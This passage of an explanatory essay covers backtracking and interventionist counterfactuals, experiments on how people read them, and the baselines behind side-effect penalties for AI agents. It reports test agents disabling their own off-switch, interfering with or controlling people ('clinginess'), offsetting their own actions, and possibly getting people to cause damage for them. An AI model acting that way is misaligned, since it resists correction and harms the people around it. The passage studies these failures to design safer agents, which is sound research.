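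Vandenburgh accepts that backtracking is often the wrong way to make decisions. Central banks normally lower interest rates in response to economic conditions. A banker who reasoned "if I lowered rates, conditions would be as they usually are when rates fall" would mistake a correlation for an effect. To avoid this, Vandenburgh adds a background variable for influences on interest rates other than economic conditions. Economists already use such variables and estimate these policy "shocks", for example from the gap between the actual US rate and the rate that futures markets predicted.

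More generally, a modeller can add a variable that is normally OFF and overrides an equation when it is not. This makes the interventionist route available, but Vandenburgh's rule considers every minimal route. In the firing squad, A could fail to shoot because of the override or because there was no order. The prisoner dies on the first route and lives on the second, so neither outcome is what "would have" happened. To get Pearl's answer, the modeller also has to exclude the second route. Vandenburgh shows how to restrict the rule further, in the spirit of Hiddleston, to favour changes that are "as minor and as late as is lawfully possible".

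An appendix by von Kügelgen and colleagues uses the same device with probabilities. Each variable Vᵢ gets a switch Rᵢ, whose value is either "obs" or one of the values that Vᵢ can take:

Vᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ) if Rᵢ = obs, and Vᵢ := Rᵢ otherwise

The switches are extra background variables, and the backtracking conditional covers them too, so it can represent which equations would more easily have failed. Setting every switch to "obs" in both worlds gives ordinary backtracking. One recovers the interventionist counterfactual for X = x by setting X's switch in the alternative world to x, leaving all other switches in both worlds at "obs", and requiring the original background variables to keep their actual values. Without this last requirement, the court might still have decided differently even with the switch set.

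Between these extremes, the choice of reading depends on the relative size of two probabilities. Suppose the court's decision would differ with probability c and, independently, a switch would stop A from shooting with probability m. If A had not shot, the probability that there was no order is c/(c + m − cm), the same formula as for a failure of nerve. Switches also make otherwise infeasible antecedents feasible, provided that the necessary violations have nonzero probability under the conditional. But the modeller has to decide how probable a failure of each equation is, and cannot estimate this from observations of a system that never breaks its equations. Von Kügelgen and colleagues present the construction as a first attempt at a unified theory.

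### Backtracking only far enough to stay realistic

Machine learning gives a practical reason to limit interventions. In *Natural Counterfactuals With Necessary Backtracking*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) imagine a fast bus that brakes suddenly, so that Tom falls and injures Jerry. An intervention keeps Tom standing while the bus brakes just as hard. There may be no data on anyone staying upright in that situation, so a model trained on past cases could not reliably predict what would follow. The researchers suggest supposing instead that the bus slowed down gradually.

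Their method does this only when necessary. Let A be the variable in the antecedent, a* its new value, and an(A) the actual values of A and all its observed ancestors. The method chooses new values an(A)* by solving the following problem:

minimise D(an(A), an(A)*)
subject to A = a* and g(an(A)*) > ε

D measures the distance from what actually happened. The simpler version measures changes in the observed variables, and another measures changes in the mechanisms that produce them. The function g measures how natural the new values are. Each value gets a naturalness score given the values of its direct causes, and g is the lowest of these scores. The minimum g that the modeller will accept is ε.

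Hao and colleagues offer three ways to score a value. One compares its probability density with what is typical for that mechanism. The other two measure how far the value, or the background variable behind it, lies from the nearer tail of its distribution. After solving the problem, the method intervenes on A and any ancestors that changed, then computes the effects as Pearl does.

In the linear example, what would have happened had Y been 3 instead of 2 depends heavily on ε. Let g be the smaller of the tail probabilities of the background variables behind X and Y. Keeping X at 1 requires U_Y to be 2, which has a tail probability of about 0.023.

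| ε | Permitted range of U_X and U_Y | X | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −2.33 to 2.33 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.05 | −1.64 to 1.64 | about 1.36 | about 3.36 |
| 0.10 | −1.28 to 1.28 | no solution | no solution |

At the lowest threshold, the answer is interventionist. At the middle threshold, U_Y = 2 is too unusual, so X must change just enough to bring U_Y back into range. At the highest threshold, no permitted values of U_X and U_Y add up to 3. An antecedent can therefore be infeasible here because it is too unusual, even though the equations allow it.

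Hao and colleagues report that their method gives better results than non-backtracking counterfactuals on both simulated and real data. This supports the method as a way to avoid unreliable predictions, but does not show that it answers the original question better, since a gradual stop is a different case from standing still during a sudden stop, and easier to predict. Hao and colleagues say explicitly that they are not proposing a uniquely correct semantics.

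### Choosing what may differ

The proposal of de Aguas and Jullum from October 2026 makes the modeller name the background variables that may change. Write the background as u = (e, ē), where e contains the variables in the scope and ē contains the rest. A scope-restricted backtracking conditional has the form

P_B(e*, ē* | e, ē) = K(e* | e, ē) if ē* = ē, and 0 otherwise

K gives the probability of each alternative value of the background variables in the scope. Background variables outside the scope keep their actual values in both worlds, but new values in the scope still affect everything downstream. The calculation otherwise follows the three steps for ordinary backtracking. If the scope is empty, the two worlds cannot differ. A scope that contains every background variable gives full backtracking.

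A distance-based conditional merely discourages changes, whereas a scope forbids them. In the linear example, with Y = 3 as the antecedent, the possibilities are:

| What may change | How Y becomes 3 | X and Z |
|---|---|---|
| The equation for Y, by do(Y = 3) | The constant 3 replaces the equation | 1 and 3 |
| U_Y | Y's own background changes | 1 and 3 |
| U_X | X changes upstream | 2 and 4 |
| U_X and U_Y | They share the change | A distribution that depends on K |
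| All three | U_X and U_Y share the change | The same averages, but more uncertainty about Z |
| U_Z | It cannot | Infeasible |

De Aguas and Jullum prove that enlarging a scope never makes a feasible antecedent infeasible, as long as the wider conditional still permits every change the narrower one did. In particular, it must permit changes that leave the newly added variables as they were. Scopes are not ordered in this way when neither contains the other, as with {U_Y} and {U_Z}.

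They also ask when a restricted backtracking query gives the same answer as an intervention policy. Such a policy sets some of the model's variables, which they call the frontier, to new values that may depend on their actual values and on other facts about the case. They prove that two conditions are sufficient:

1. **The frontier captures the whole change.** Once one knows the frontier's new values, setting them by intervention in the actual background reproduces the alternative values of every variable in the query.
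2. **The choice of values reveals nothing more about their effects.** Among cases with the same known facts, learning that backtracking selected a certain frontier value gives no further information about how the case would respond to that value.

The linear example can fail the first condition. If only U_X may change, Z becomes 4. Intervening to set Y to 3 leaves X at 1, so Z becomes only 3. Setting X to 2 reproduces all the values, so X, but not Y, is a suitable frontier for this query.

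De Aguas and Jullum construct an abstract model that fails the second condition. It can be read as a story about a drug. Nobody in a group took the drug, and nobody recovered. The drug would have worked for half of them, but the observations don't show which half. Suppose the background change that would have led people to take the drug affects only those for whom it works. Under backtracking, everyone who takes the drug recovers. Under a policy that gives it to a random half of the group, the same number of people take it, but only half of them recover, because who takes the drug no longer depends on whom it helps.

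Even when both conditions hold, the policy may be useless as advice. If it depends on the outcome, nobody can follow it before the outcome is known, so it only redescribes a diagnosis. De Aguas and Jullum add that recourse requires variables that a person can change and a policy that achieves enough.

### Does the question decide?

Each of Woodward's examples fits its reading because the other reading would make the question pointless. Interventions never change the past, so they can't show how the past would have had to differ. Backtracking can't distinguish X causing Y from a common cause producing both. The central banker's question clearly calls for the interventionist reading too, because someone deciding on an interest rate needs to know its effects under present economic conditions.

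Other questions give less guidance. Fisher imagines physicists who detect a photon and say that if it had arrived a moment earlier, their careers would have been made. They mean that it would have travelled faster than light. Someone else could use the same "if" clause to say that the photon would have set off earlier. Backtracking is possible here, so a rule to backtrack whenever possible gives the wrong reading of the physicists' remark. Fisher leaves it to pragmatics, the study of how context affects meaning, to explain when people intend a law to be broken.

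The purpose of a counterfactual does not always determine which reading to use. Hao and colleagues list allocating responsibility among the uses of non-backtracking counterfactuals, but they also note that the law might excuse Tom because the sudden braking left him no alternative. In that case, they say, asking what would have happened if he had stood still may be irrelevant or even misleading.

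Choosing to backtrack also leaves the scope undecided, and in the linear example the answer depends on the scope. "The question decides" therefore works as a rule only when the question indicates what may vary. Otherwise, the dispute becomes one about which scope to choose.

Vandenburgh treats such disputes as disagreements about the causal model. In the rooftop example, one speaker's model has jumping lead to death, while Beth's includes something that would prevent it. In Vandenburgh's version, Beth claims that this safeguard probably exists in the actual world. But in Khoo's version there is no net, and Beth says only that there would have been one if Smith had jumped. To represent her claim, the equation for jumping has to include Smith's good sense, so that he jumps only if there is a net. The unchanged equations then imply that if he had jumped, there would have been a net.

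Such a dispute is partly factual. Evidence about how often riflemen disobey bears on whether A's nerve belongs in the model, and court records bear on how close the decision was. But if both A's nerve and the court's decision could have been different, the facts don't determine which to hold fixed. Someone who wants to know whether A's shot made a difference should hold the court's order fixed, while someone who wants to know how the prisoner might have been spared should let it vary. Both people might start by asking what would have happened if A had not shot, but that question is not specific enough to determine the scope.

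## How people read counterfactuals

People usually read findings of responsibility and explanations of decisions, so it matters how they understand the "if". Suppose an accident report contains the sentence "The cyclist would have been unhurt if the car had not swerved." Some readers will imagine the car driving straight on in the same traffic, while others will imagine that there was nothing to swerve around. Psychologists have studied this difference mainly with versions of the firing squad example in which machine parts replace the people.

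### Machines with linked parts

In the usual machine, part A makes B and C run, and B and C make D run. All four are running, and the experimenter asks what would have happened if B had not run. As in the firing squad, the interventionist answer is that A and C would still have run, and so would D if C alone can drive it. The backtracking answer is that none of the parts would have run, provided the links are completely reliable.

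Early results conflicted. Steven Sloman and David Lagnado tested an abstract description with this structure in 2005. *Back on track* (Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado, 2013) reports that most participants in that study gave interventionist answers: 80% said that D would still have occurred without B, and 79% said that A would have. Lance Rips's four experiments in 2010 leaned towards backtracking. According to Lucas and Kemp, the experiments used machines in which A and B acted on C. Rips varied whether A and B "always" or only "usually" made C run, whether C needed both of them, and how often they ran. The answers didn't fit either theory closely, but they came nearer to Hiddleston's, which lets the past vary to preserve the laws.

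Edwards and Rips (2012), in *Explanations of Counterfactual Inferences*, tested whether the wording mattered. They ran two experiments, each with 32 students and eight four-part machines. One group read that a part "had not operated" and the other that it "had failed". Edwards and Rips scored an answer as 1 if it said another part would have run, −1 if it said the part would not have run, and 0 if it said the part might or might not have run. On the questions where the two readings give different answers, purely interventionist answers would average 1, while purely backtracking answers would average between −1 and 0.

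| | "had not operated" | "had failed" |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | −0.27 | 0.17 |
| Second experiment | −0.25 | 0.27 |

"Failed" suggests a fault inside the part, so it gives no evidence about the parts that drive it. The word moved people towards the interventionist reading, but their average stayed far below 1. In the first experiment, students also explained their answers. Those who read "had not operated" reasoned back from the part to its causes in 65% of their explanations, compared with 32% for "had failed".

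Students' answers also depended on how reliably A made B run. When A "always" did so, they tended to conclude that A would have been off, but when A only "usually" did so, they tended to suppose that A was still running and B had not responded this time. Rips and Edwards (2013) also report in *Inference and Explanation in Counterfactual Reasoning* that answers depended on both wording and reliability.

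### The order of the questions

Gerstenberg and colleagues suspected that question order explained part of the conflict. Sloman and Lagnado had asked about D before A, while Rips and Edwards had let people choose the order, and most had started with A. People have to think about why B didn't run to say what A would have done, but they can say what D would have done just by noting that C is still there.

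They first repeated the "had not operated" version online with 40 people, who each answered 72 questions about eight machines. The average answers correlated at 0.92 with the earlier ones. For the reliable machine in which D needs both B and C, 24 people gave the full backtracking pattern when B was the part that had not run, and 8 gave the interventionist pattern.

They then recruited 320 new people and showed each a single reliable machine. Half answered about A first, then C, then D, and the other half answered in the reverse order. When every part was running and either B or C was enough to drive D, the average answer about D was 0 for those who started with A and 0.5 for those who started with D. When D needed both B and C, the two groups did not differ significantly, as expected, because D then stops on either reading.

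The order of the questions also mattered in a machine where nothing was running and D needed both B and C. If B had run, D would have run only if C had run too, and concluding that C would have run requires backtracking to A. The average answer about D was 0 among people asked about A first and −0.58 among those asked about D first.

Across all the machines, the complete sets of answers divided as follows:

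| Pattern of answers | Cause (A) first | Effect (D) first |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 36 | 15 |
| Interventionist | 42 | 68 |
| Neither | 82 | 77 |
| Total | 160 | 160 |

Asking about the cause first more than doubled the number of consistent backtrackers, but slightly more people still gave consistent interventionist answers. About half the participants fitted neither pattern. Gerstenberg and colleagues think people work through a machine one part at a time. Someone who has said that D and C would have run without B must then decide whether A was on and B had a fault, or A was off and C started by itself. Answers about A were in fact closer to "might or might not" than answers about C or D.

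Backtracking was also much less common than in the 40-person study, although the wording was the same. Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that seeing many machines, some reliable and some not, encouraged people to think about each machine as a whole, but they did not test this.

*Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning* (Navarre, Quillien and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the answers of these 320 people and proposed that people treat their earlier answers as facts about the alternative world. Someone who has just said that D would have run has reason to think that C ran, and therefore that A ran, so the best explanation for B not running is that the link between A and B failed. Someone who starts with A has no earlier answer to treat as fact and may decide that A was off, in which case C and D were probably off too.

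The researchers compared four models: one with backtracking, one with this memory, one with both and one with neither. They fitted each model to seven of the eight experimental conditions and tested it on the eighth, repeating this so that each condition was the test once. The table gives each model's average prediction error. Random guessing has an error of 83.2.

| | Remembers earlier answers | Treats each question afresh |
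|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 64.6 | 75.4 |
| Interventionist | 72.2 | 77.2 |

The best model carries each earlier answer forward with a probability of 0.66. Memory matters at least as much here as the choice of reading, since an interventionist model with memory does better than a backtracking model without it. The best model needs a test on new participants because it has ten adjustable parameters and the conditions it had to predict closely resembled those it was fitted to.

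In this model, people always backtrack, but often only to a hidden condition next to the part in question, such as a loose connection. The visible parts upstream then stay unchanged, so the answers look interventionist. The nerve variable in the firing squad example has the same effect. Answers about visible parts therefore can't show whether someone imagined an intervention or a hidden local cause.

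In Edwards and Rips's second experiment, students also chose the best explanation of why the part had not run. They chose explanations consistent with the machine's rules 61% of the time, such as A being off or an unreliable link happening not to work, and chose a broken part, a broken connection or outside interference 21% of the time. When the links were unreliable, both kinds of explanation left A running, and students still preferred the kind consistent with the rules. This fits the idea that many apparently interventionist answers come from backtracking a short distance.

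### Changing the past to make a claim true

In these experiments people had to work out a consequence for themselves, but in ordinary conversation a speaker usually asserts the whole counterfactual and the listener has to make sense of it. *Conditions for Backtracking with Counterfactual Conditionals* (Han, Jiménez-Leal and Sloman, 2014) proposes that listeners backtrack if and only if the claim would not otherwise be true.

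Their first experiment contrasts two remarks about John, who is drinking at a birthday party. The first is that if he weren't drinking, he wouldn't have brought a gift. Drinking doesn't cause people to bring gifts, so this makes sense only if John is not at the party. The second is that if he weren't drinking, he wouldn't act wildly, which makes sense even if he is still at the party. The 128 people whose answers counted were more likely to say that the speaker was asking the listener to assume a different common cause, in this case John's absence from the party, for the first kind of remark than for the second.

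A follow-up with 109 people was meant to rule out a rival explanation, that gifts are more closely tied to parties than wild behaviour is. Participants rated how probable the common cause would be without the consequent, and the average was 49 out of 100 for the second kind of remark and 44 for the first. Han and colleagues take this to support their view. But in their example, people rated how likely a woman was to be pregnant if she were not buying baby furniture, or if she were not gaining weight. On that description, a higher rating means the missing effect is weaker evidence against the cause, which would favour the rival explanation.

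Their second experiment avoids this problem by using an abstract machine with three parts, all off. The 73 students read "If B were operating, then C would be operating" and were asked whether A would be operating. When A drove B and C separately, so that only A could connect them, 25 of 37 said yes. When B also drove C directly, 13 of 36 said yes. People backtracked more when only backtracking could make the conditional true, but "if and only if" is too strong, because about a third of each group did the opposite of what the rule predicts.

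A third experiment, with 97 people, used claims that reason from an effect to a cause. In one, a parent says that buying a certain toy would have meant that their son's birthday was near. On a scale from 1 to 5, people gave an average rating of 3.45 to the suggestion that the speaker was asking the listener to assume the toy was available, which the purchase requires. They gave 1.95 to the suggestion that the listener should assume it was Christmas, another possible reason to buy a toy. For claims that reason from a cause to an effect, such as that the son would have been very happy if the speaker had bought the toy, the average rating for availability was 2.92. Listeners seem to add only the conditions that a claim needs.

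### Fitting a model to the answers

In Lucas and Kemp's model, each background variable either keeps its actual value or is redrawn at random. They tested the model in six experiments about hormones in mice. Of the 111 people who took part in the counterfactual versions, 64 answered all nine check questions correctly and stayed in the analysis.

In the first experiment, hormones A and B are both rare and don't affect each other, but one mouse has both. On average, people gave a probability of 0.53 that the mouse would still have had B if they had observed that it lacked A, and 0.72 if a special food had prevented A. Pearl's account gives 1 in both cases, because nothing about B has changed.

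In the second experiment, A causes B and B causes C. People were more likely to keep A as it was when the food had prevented B than when they had only observed that B was absent. This repeats an earlier finding by Sloman and Lagnado.

The fourth experiment tested whether people change as little as possible when they imagine a counterfactual. Either A or B is enough to produce C, and almost all mice have both, but this mouse has none of the three. If it had had C, it would have needed only one of the two causes, so a rule that allows only the smallest change gives each cause a probability of 0.5. People judged both A and B more likely than not to be present, so they were willing to imagine a larger change when it led to a more normal mouse.

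Lucas and Kemp compared the average answers in all six experiments with the predictions of five models:

| Model | Correlation with average answers |
|---|---|
| Lucas and Kemp's | 0.95 |
| A mixture of Pearl's and one that ignores the actual world | 0.83 |
| Rips's, based on Hiddleston's smallest changes | 0.70 |
| One that ignores the actual world | 0.66 |
| Pearl's | 0.21 |

Their model was also the best fit for more than half of the individual participants. It fit the data from Rips's four experiments only slightly better than Rips's own model did, with a correlation of 0.86 against 0.85, but it used one adjustable parameter instead of two.

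The low figure for Pearl's model partly reflects how people use a confidence scale. In the first experiment, a comparison group had no information about whether the mouse had B. They should have given the base rate, about 0.1, but their averages were 0.41 and 0.46. A model that predicts certainty will fit poorly when people's answers cluster towards the middle of the scale. Lucas and Kemp checked this by allowing for random guessing in Pearl's model. This sharply reduced the model's errors, but they were still more than twice as large as those of Lucas and Kemp's own model.

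The stability that best fitted their data was 0.53. Navarre and colleagues fitted the same parameter to data from the 320 people in the question-order experiment and found a best value close to 1, or 0.29 if the model had no memory of earlier answers. A designer therefore can't get a standard human value for a backtracking conditional from these experiments.

### From reading to blame

The alternatives that people imagine affect whom they blame, though none of these experiments asked people to assign fault. Lucas and Kemp cite earlier studies in which people more readily imagined changes to exceptional events than to routine ones, and to voluntary choices than to involuntary events such as an asthma attack. In their example, a student who usually prepares well fails an exam of a kind that is usually hard. If the student imagines having passed and backtracks to the probable cause, good preparation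 is a more likely explanation than an easy exam, so the student will probably blame their own lack of preparation.

Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*, give a similar explanation of how people choose causes. They argue that people imagine alternatives that were both likely in advance and similar to what happened, then pick the factor most strongly correlated with the outcome across those alternatives.

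If the results for machines carry over to accident reports, small choices of wording and order will change what readers conclude. "If the brakes had failed" encourages readers to imagine the same road, while "if the car had not braked" may lead them to imagine that there was nothing on the road to brake for. They should be more likely to imagine an empty road if the report discusses why the car braked before it discusses the crash. A writer can prevent the confusion by saying what stays the same.

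A popular reading of a counterfactual isn't necessarily the right one for deciding fault. People's answers change depending on whether they are asked about the captain or the prisoner first, but a rifleman's responsibility can't depend on the order of an investigator's questions. Common usage matters even less for a side-effect penalty, because a program calculates the baseline from a formula and nobody has to interpret an "if".

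## The counterfactual inside each side-effect penalty

The rule that a program uses to compute its baseline determines which counterfactual its side-effect penalty contains. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide a penalty into two parts: a baseline state, and a measure of how far the actual state deviates from it. At each step the agent receives

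r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task, sₜ is the state of the world at step t, and aₜ is the agent's action. The next state is sₜ₊₁, the baseline state for the same moment is s′ₜ₊₁, and d measures the deviation from it. The designer chooses β, the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, an agent will walk around a vase, because breaking it would save only a little time, but will still break eggs to make an omelette, because it can't earn the reward otherwise.

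### Four baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, s₀. It works well if only the agent changes the environment. Otherwise, the agent has a reason to prevent changes unrelated to its task, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. In their example, a conveyor belt in a restaurant carries sushi towards a customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the agent can't restore the starting state, so it can lower its penalty by taking the sushi off the belt first.

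The initial-inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. "Doing nothing" usually means taking a no-op action at every step, which has the same effect as switching the agent off. The customer eats the sushi in this baseline too, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. But suppose the agent's task is to take a vase off a belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so even after the agent has collected its reward, it continues to be penalized for as long as the vase is whole. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

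To prevent offsetting, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed the stepwise-inaction baseline, which replaces only the agent's latest action with a no-op. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent is penalized for the rescue only once. However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a belt that will break it two steps later, the vase is still whole when the program compares the actual state with the baseline. By the time the vase breaks, it is broken in the baseline too, so the agent isn't penalized for breaking it.

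The remedy is for the program to compare what would happen if the agent acted now and then did nothing with what would happen if it did nothing from now on. The vase breaks only in the first case, so the agent is penalized for putting it on the belt. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) treats this as a separate baseline, future inaction.

Future inaction is a poor baseline for tasks that are dangerous to abandon. A self-driving car on a winding road would crash if it stopped steering. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. The agent can also be penalized for damage that never happens. If it pushes a vase off a table intending to catch it, the vase breaks in the simulated future where the agent does nothing more.

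One could instead evaluate a plan several steps long, but Naiff and Goel note that this brings back offsetting within the plan. They don't think all offsetting is bad, since a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again.

| Baseline | Comparison state | Actions replaced by no-ops | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was at the start | None | Interference |
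| Initial inaction | The world now, had the agent never acted | All so far | Offsetting |
| Stepwise inaction | The world now, had the agent skipped its latest action | The latest | Delayed effects |
| Future inaction | The world later, if the agent does nothing from now on | The present one and all later ones | Tasks that are dangerous to abandon |

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) presents the choice of baseline as a tradeoff, which changing the task reward can ease. If the agent earns its reward only while the vase stays safe, it loses that reward by putting the vase back on the belt, and the initial-inaction baseline becomes usable again.

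### Why a no-op is an intervention

One can write an agent and its surroundings as a structural causal model with two equations for each step:

Aₜ := π(Sₜ)
Sₜ₊₁ := f(Sₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ)

The policy π chooses an action in each state, and the background variable Uₜ contains the chance events of that step. To compute a stepwise-inaction baseline, a simulator applies the intervention do(Aₜ = no-op), which replaces the first equation with Aₜ := no-op and leaves the second unchanged. It then runs forward from the actual state Sₜ. For the initial-inaction baseline, the simulator makes the same replacement at every step so far. Krakovna and colleagues computed their baselines this way, using a perfect model of each environment to simulate the no-ops.

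When the baseline substitutes a no-op for the agent's action, the agent does nothing, even if its policy is to always rescue the vase. A backtracking baseline would have to change something earlier so that the policy chose the no-op, which can give a different penalty.

The starting-state baseline doesn't replace any equation because it only records an earlier state. Future inaction intervenes in both branches. Even the branch in which the agent acts now replaces all its later actions with no-ops, so neither branch has to match what actually happens.

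### Two ways to measure the deviation

Krakovna and colleagues' measure, relative reachability, is based on which states the agent could still bring about. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γ^N], taken over all policies

N is the number of steps needed to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant states count for less. If γ = 1, R is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching y. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline:

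d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0), summed over all |S| states x

Their worked example has two vases, which the agent can break but not mend. There are four states: both vases are whole, only A is broken, only B is broken, or both are broken. Suppose the agent has broken A, and γ = 1. If both vases are whole in the baseline, the agent could reach all four states from there. From the actual state, it can no longer reach "both whole" or "only B broken", so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. If only B is broken in the baseline, the only state the agent has lost access to is "only B broken", so the penalty is 1/4 = 0.25.

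The size of the penalty depends on the baseline. Suppose a gust of wind will break B unless the agent holds on to it, and the agent breaks A, so both vases end up broken. Compared with the starting state, the agent has lost three of the four states, and its penalty is 0.75. The penalty would be 0.5 if the agent did nothing, and zero if it held on to B and left A alone. With an inaction baseline, B breaks in the comparison state too, so the penalty is 0.25 for breaking A and zero for doing nothing.

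Turner and colleagues' measure, attainable utility preservation, asks how well the agent could pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal as well as possible. The penalty and the resulting reward are

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|
R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

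Scale(s) can be the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, no-op), which keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. Suppose each of two auxiliary goals is worth 10 if its vase stays whole and 0 if it breaks. Breaking vase A changes the first value from 10 to 0 and leaves the second at 10, so Penalty/Scale is 10/20 = 0.5. With λ = 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, the agent loses about 0.34 in reward. If it could earn 1 by a route that breaks the vase or 0.8 by a longer route that doesn't, it would take the longer one.

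Unlike relative reachability, this penalty also counts increases in what the agent can achieve. Turner and colleagues include increases because they want the agent to accept correction. An agent that avoids shutdown keeps its ability to pursue almost any goal, so penalizing only decreases would not discourage it from avoiding shutdown.

### The same gust or a new one

Now suppose the gust breaks B with probability 1/2. To compute what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, the simulator can either reuse the gust that actually came or draw a new one. If it reuses the actual gust, the background variable has the same value in both runs, and the baseline is an interventionist counterfactual in Pearl's sense. If it draws a new one, the baseline is a separate prediction of what a no-op leads to.

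A program can also compare averages. Attainable utility preservation compares Q-values, each of which is an average over chance events. Naiff and Goel note that its baseline values are therefore not random, although a baseline *state* generally is.

Krakovna and colleagues do not discuss a random gust, but one can apply their formula to it. The table gives the average penalty for four actions. The fourth is moving B to the other side of the room, assuming that each gust hits exactly one side, with both sides equally likely, and that B's position doesn't otherwise matter. The last column averages reachability over the gust before comparing, and like the other two columns it counts only decreases in reachability.

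| Action | Same gust in both runs | New gust in the baseline | Averages compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Break A | 0.375 | 0.4375 | 0.375 |
| Hold on to B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move B to the other side | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |

If the baseline uses a new gust, the agent is penalized for bad luck. A quarter of the time, B breaks in the actual run but not in the baseline, so doing nothing incurs an average penalty of 0.125. Holding on to B incurs no penalty. An inaction baseline is supposed to remove the incentive to interfere, but drawing new chance events brings it back.

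The other two methods give different penalties for moving B. The move doesn't change the probability that B breaks, so comparing averages gives a penalty of zero. But half the time, the gust breaks B in its new place and would have missed it in the old one. If both runs have the same gust, the penalty is 0.5 in those cases, or 0.25 on average. Using the same gust penalizes an action for making things worse on a particular occasion, while comparing averages penalizes it for making things worse in expectation. This distinction also matters for definitions of counterfactual harm.

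Krakovna and colleagues' experiments could not reveal these differences, because their method of estimating reachability assumes a deterministic environment. Naiff and Goel allow for chance. They describe a proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to compare the world with its baseline on billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, and suggest measuring the expected size of the largest difference. That expectation depends on whether the same chance events occur in both worlds, which the formula does not specify.

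Giving the two runs the same chance events does not keep them similar when small changes grow into large ones. Naiff and Goel observe that lifting a finger could affect the weather, and eventually which people are born. They conclude that an impact measure should count only effects that someone could predict, which is a reason to compare averages.

They also say that future inaction requires only causal reasoning, not counterfactual reasoning, because it concerns events that have not happened yet. This is right only if the agent computes the penalty before it acts. It then has no outcome to take into account, like someone planning to disable a rifle before the court has decided. But Krakovna and colleagues' formula uses the actual next state, sₜ₊₁, and by then the gust has come, so the designer must again choose between keeping that gust and drawing another.

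### Results by baseline in small grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested these baselines in grid worlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs. A score of 1 means the best possible behaviour, and 0 means the behaviour the test was designed to expose. The table gives their results for discounted relative reachability. "High" means they report good or near-optimal performance without giving a figure in the text.

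| Test | No penalty | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the sushi on the belt | 0.8 | 0 | high | high |
| Rescue the vase and leave it safe | 0.98 | high | 0 | high |
| Avoid pushing a box into a corner | 0 | high | high | high |

In the sushi and vase tests, the wrong baseline was worse than no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the penalty weight β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best true performance, so adjusting β within that range could not fix the problem. This procedure also makes the successes less impressive, because a designer outside the laboratory could not use true performance to choose β.

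The results also depended on how the penalty measured deviation from the baseline. With γ = 1 and a penalty only for decreases, relative reachability did not cause offsetting even with the initial inaction baseline. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so the agent received no penalty for it and had nothing to offset. A cruder measure, which checks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, failed the box test with every baseline. The agent has to move the box to reach its goal and cannot fully undo the move, so it received the maximum penalty whether it pushed the box into a corner or to a better position.

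Turner and colleagues used five tests, with 30 randomly generated auxiliary reward functions. Attainable utility preservation with stepwise inaction and forward simulation passed all five. With initial inaction as the baseline, it failed only the offsetting test. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent stopped a pallet that was moving towards a person, which counted as interference, and disabled its own off-switch.

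The version that made only a single-step comparison disabled the off-switch too. The Q-value after one no-op is calculated as if the agent then pursues the auxiliary goal as well as it can, which includes disabling the switch at the next step. In Turner and colleagues' example, disabling the switch immediately therefore incurs a penalty of only 1, before scaling. Comparing it with actual shutdown gives 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their discount factor of 0.996. The size of the penalty thus depends on how long the agent does nothing in the baseline.

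### When people react to the agent

The sushi customer acts the same way whatever the agent does. But suppose the agent moves a vase within reach of someone who then breaks it. Let A = 1 if the agent moves the vase, H = 1 if the person breaks it, and H := A. An intervention that sets A to 0 also makes H = 0, so the vase is intact in the baseline and the agent is penalized for what the person chose to do.

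Researchers call this problem clinginess. An agent penalized for other people's actions has a reason to control those people, for example by stopping everyone near it from breaking vases. The starting-state baseline causes clinginess directly, while the initial-inaction baseline causes it whenever people respond to the agent. The initial-inaction baseline would probably also include the effects of a different system, because engineers whose new system did nothing would decide that it was broken and try another design.

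One could keep the person's action as it actually was and set only the agent's action to a no-op, which in the example means A = 0 and H = 1. The vase then breaks in both cases, so the agent receives no penalty. But the baseline now contains a person breaking a vase that they could not reach.

Turner and colleagues intended stepwise inaction to allow for other agents' responses. If the person breaks the vase one step after the agent moves it, the new baseline already includes the vase being within reach and the person breaking it, so the agent is penalized at most for moving the vase. But the agent could then avoid penalties by getting people to do the damage for it. Simulating the person's later response would prevent this, but it would also penalize the agent for the person's choice again.

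No baseline can resolve this without a judgment about responsibility. Someone has to decide whether a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint should count differently from one who decides to break it, when both may be reacting to something the agent did.

### Side effects of language-model agents

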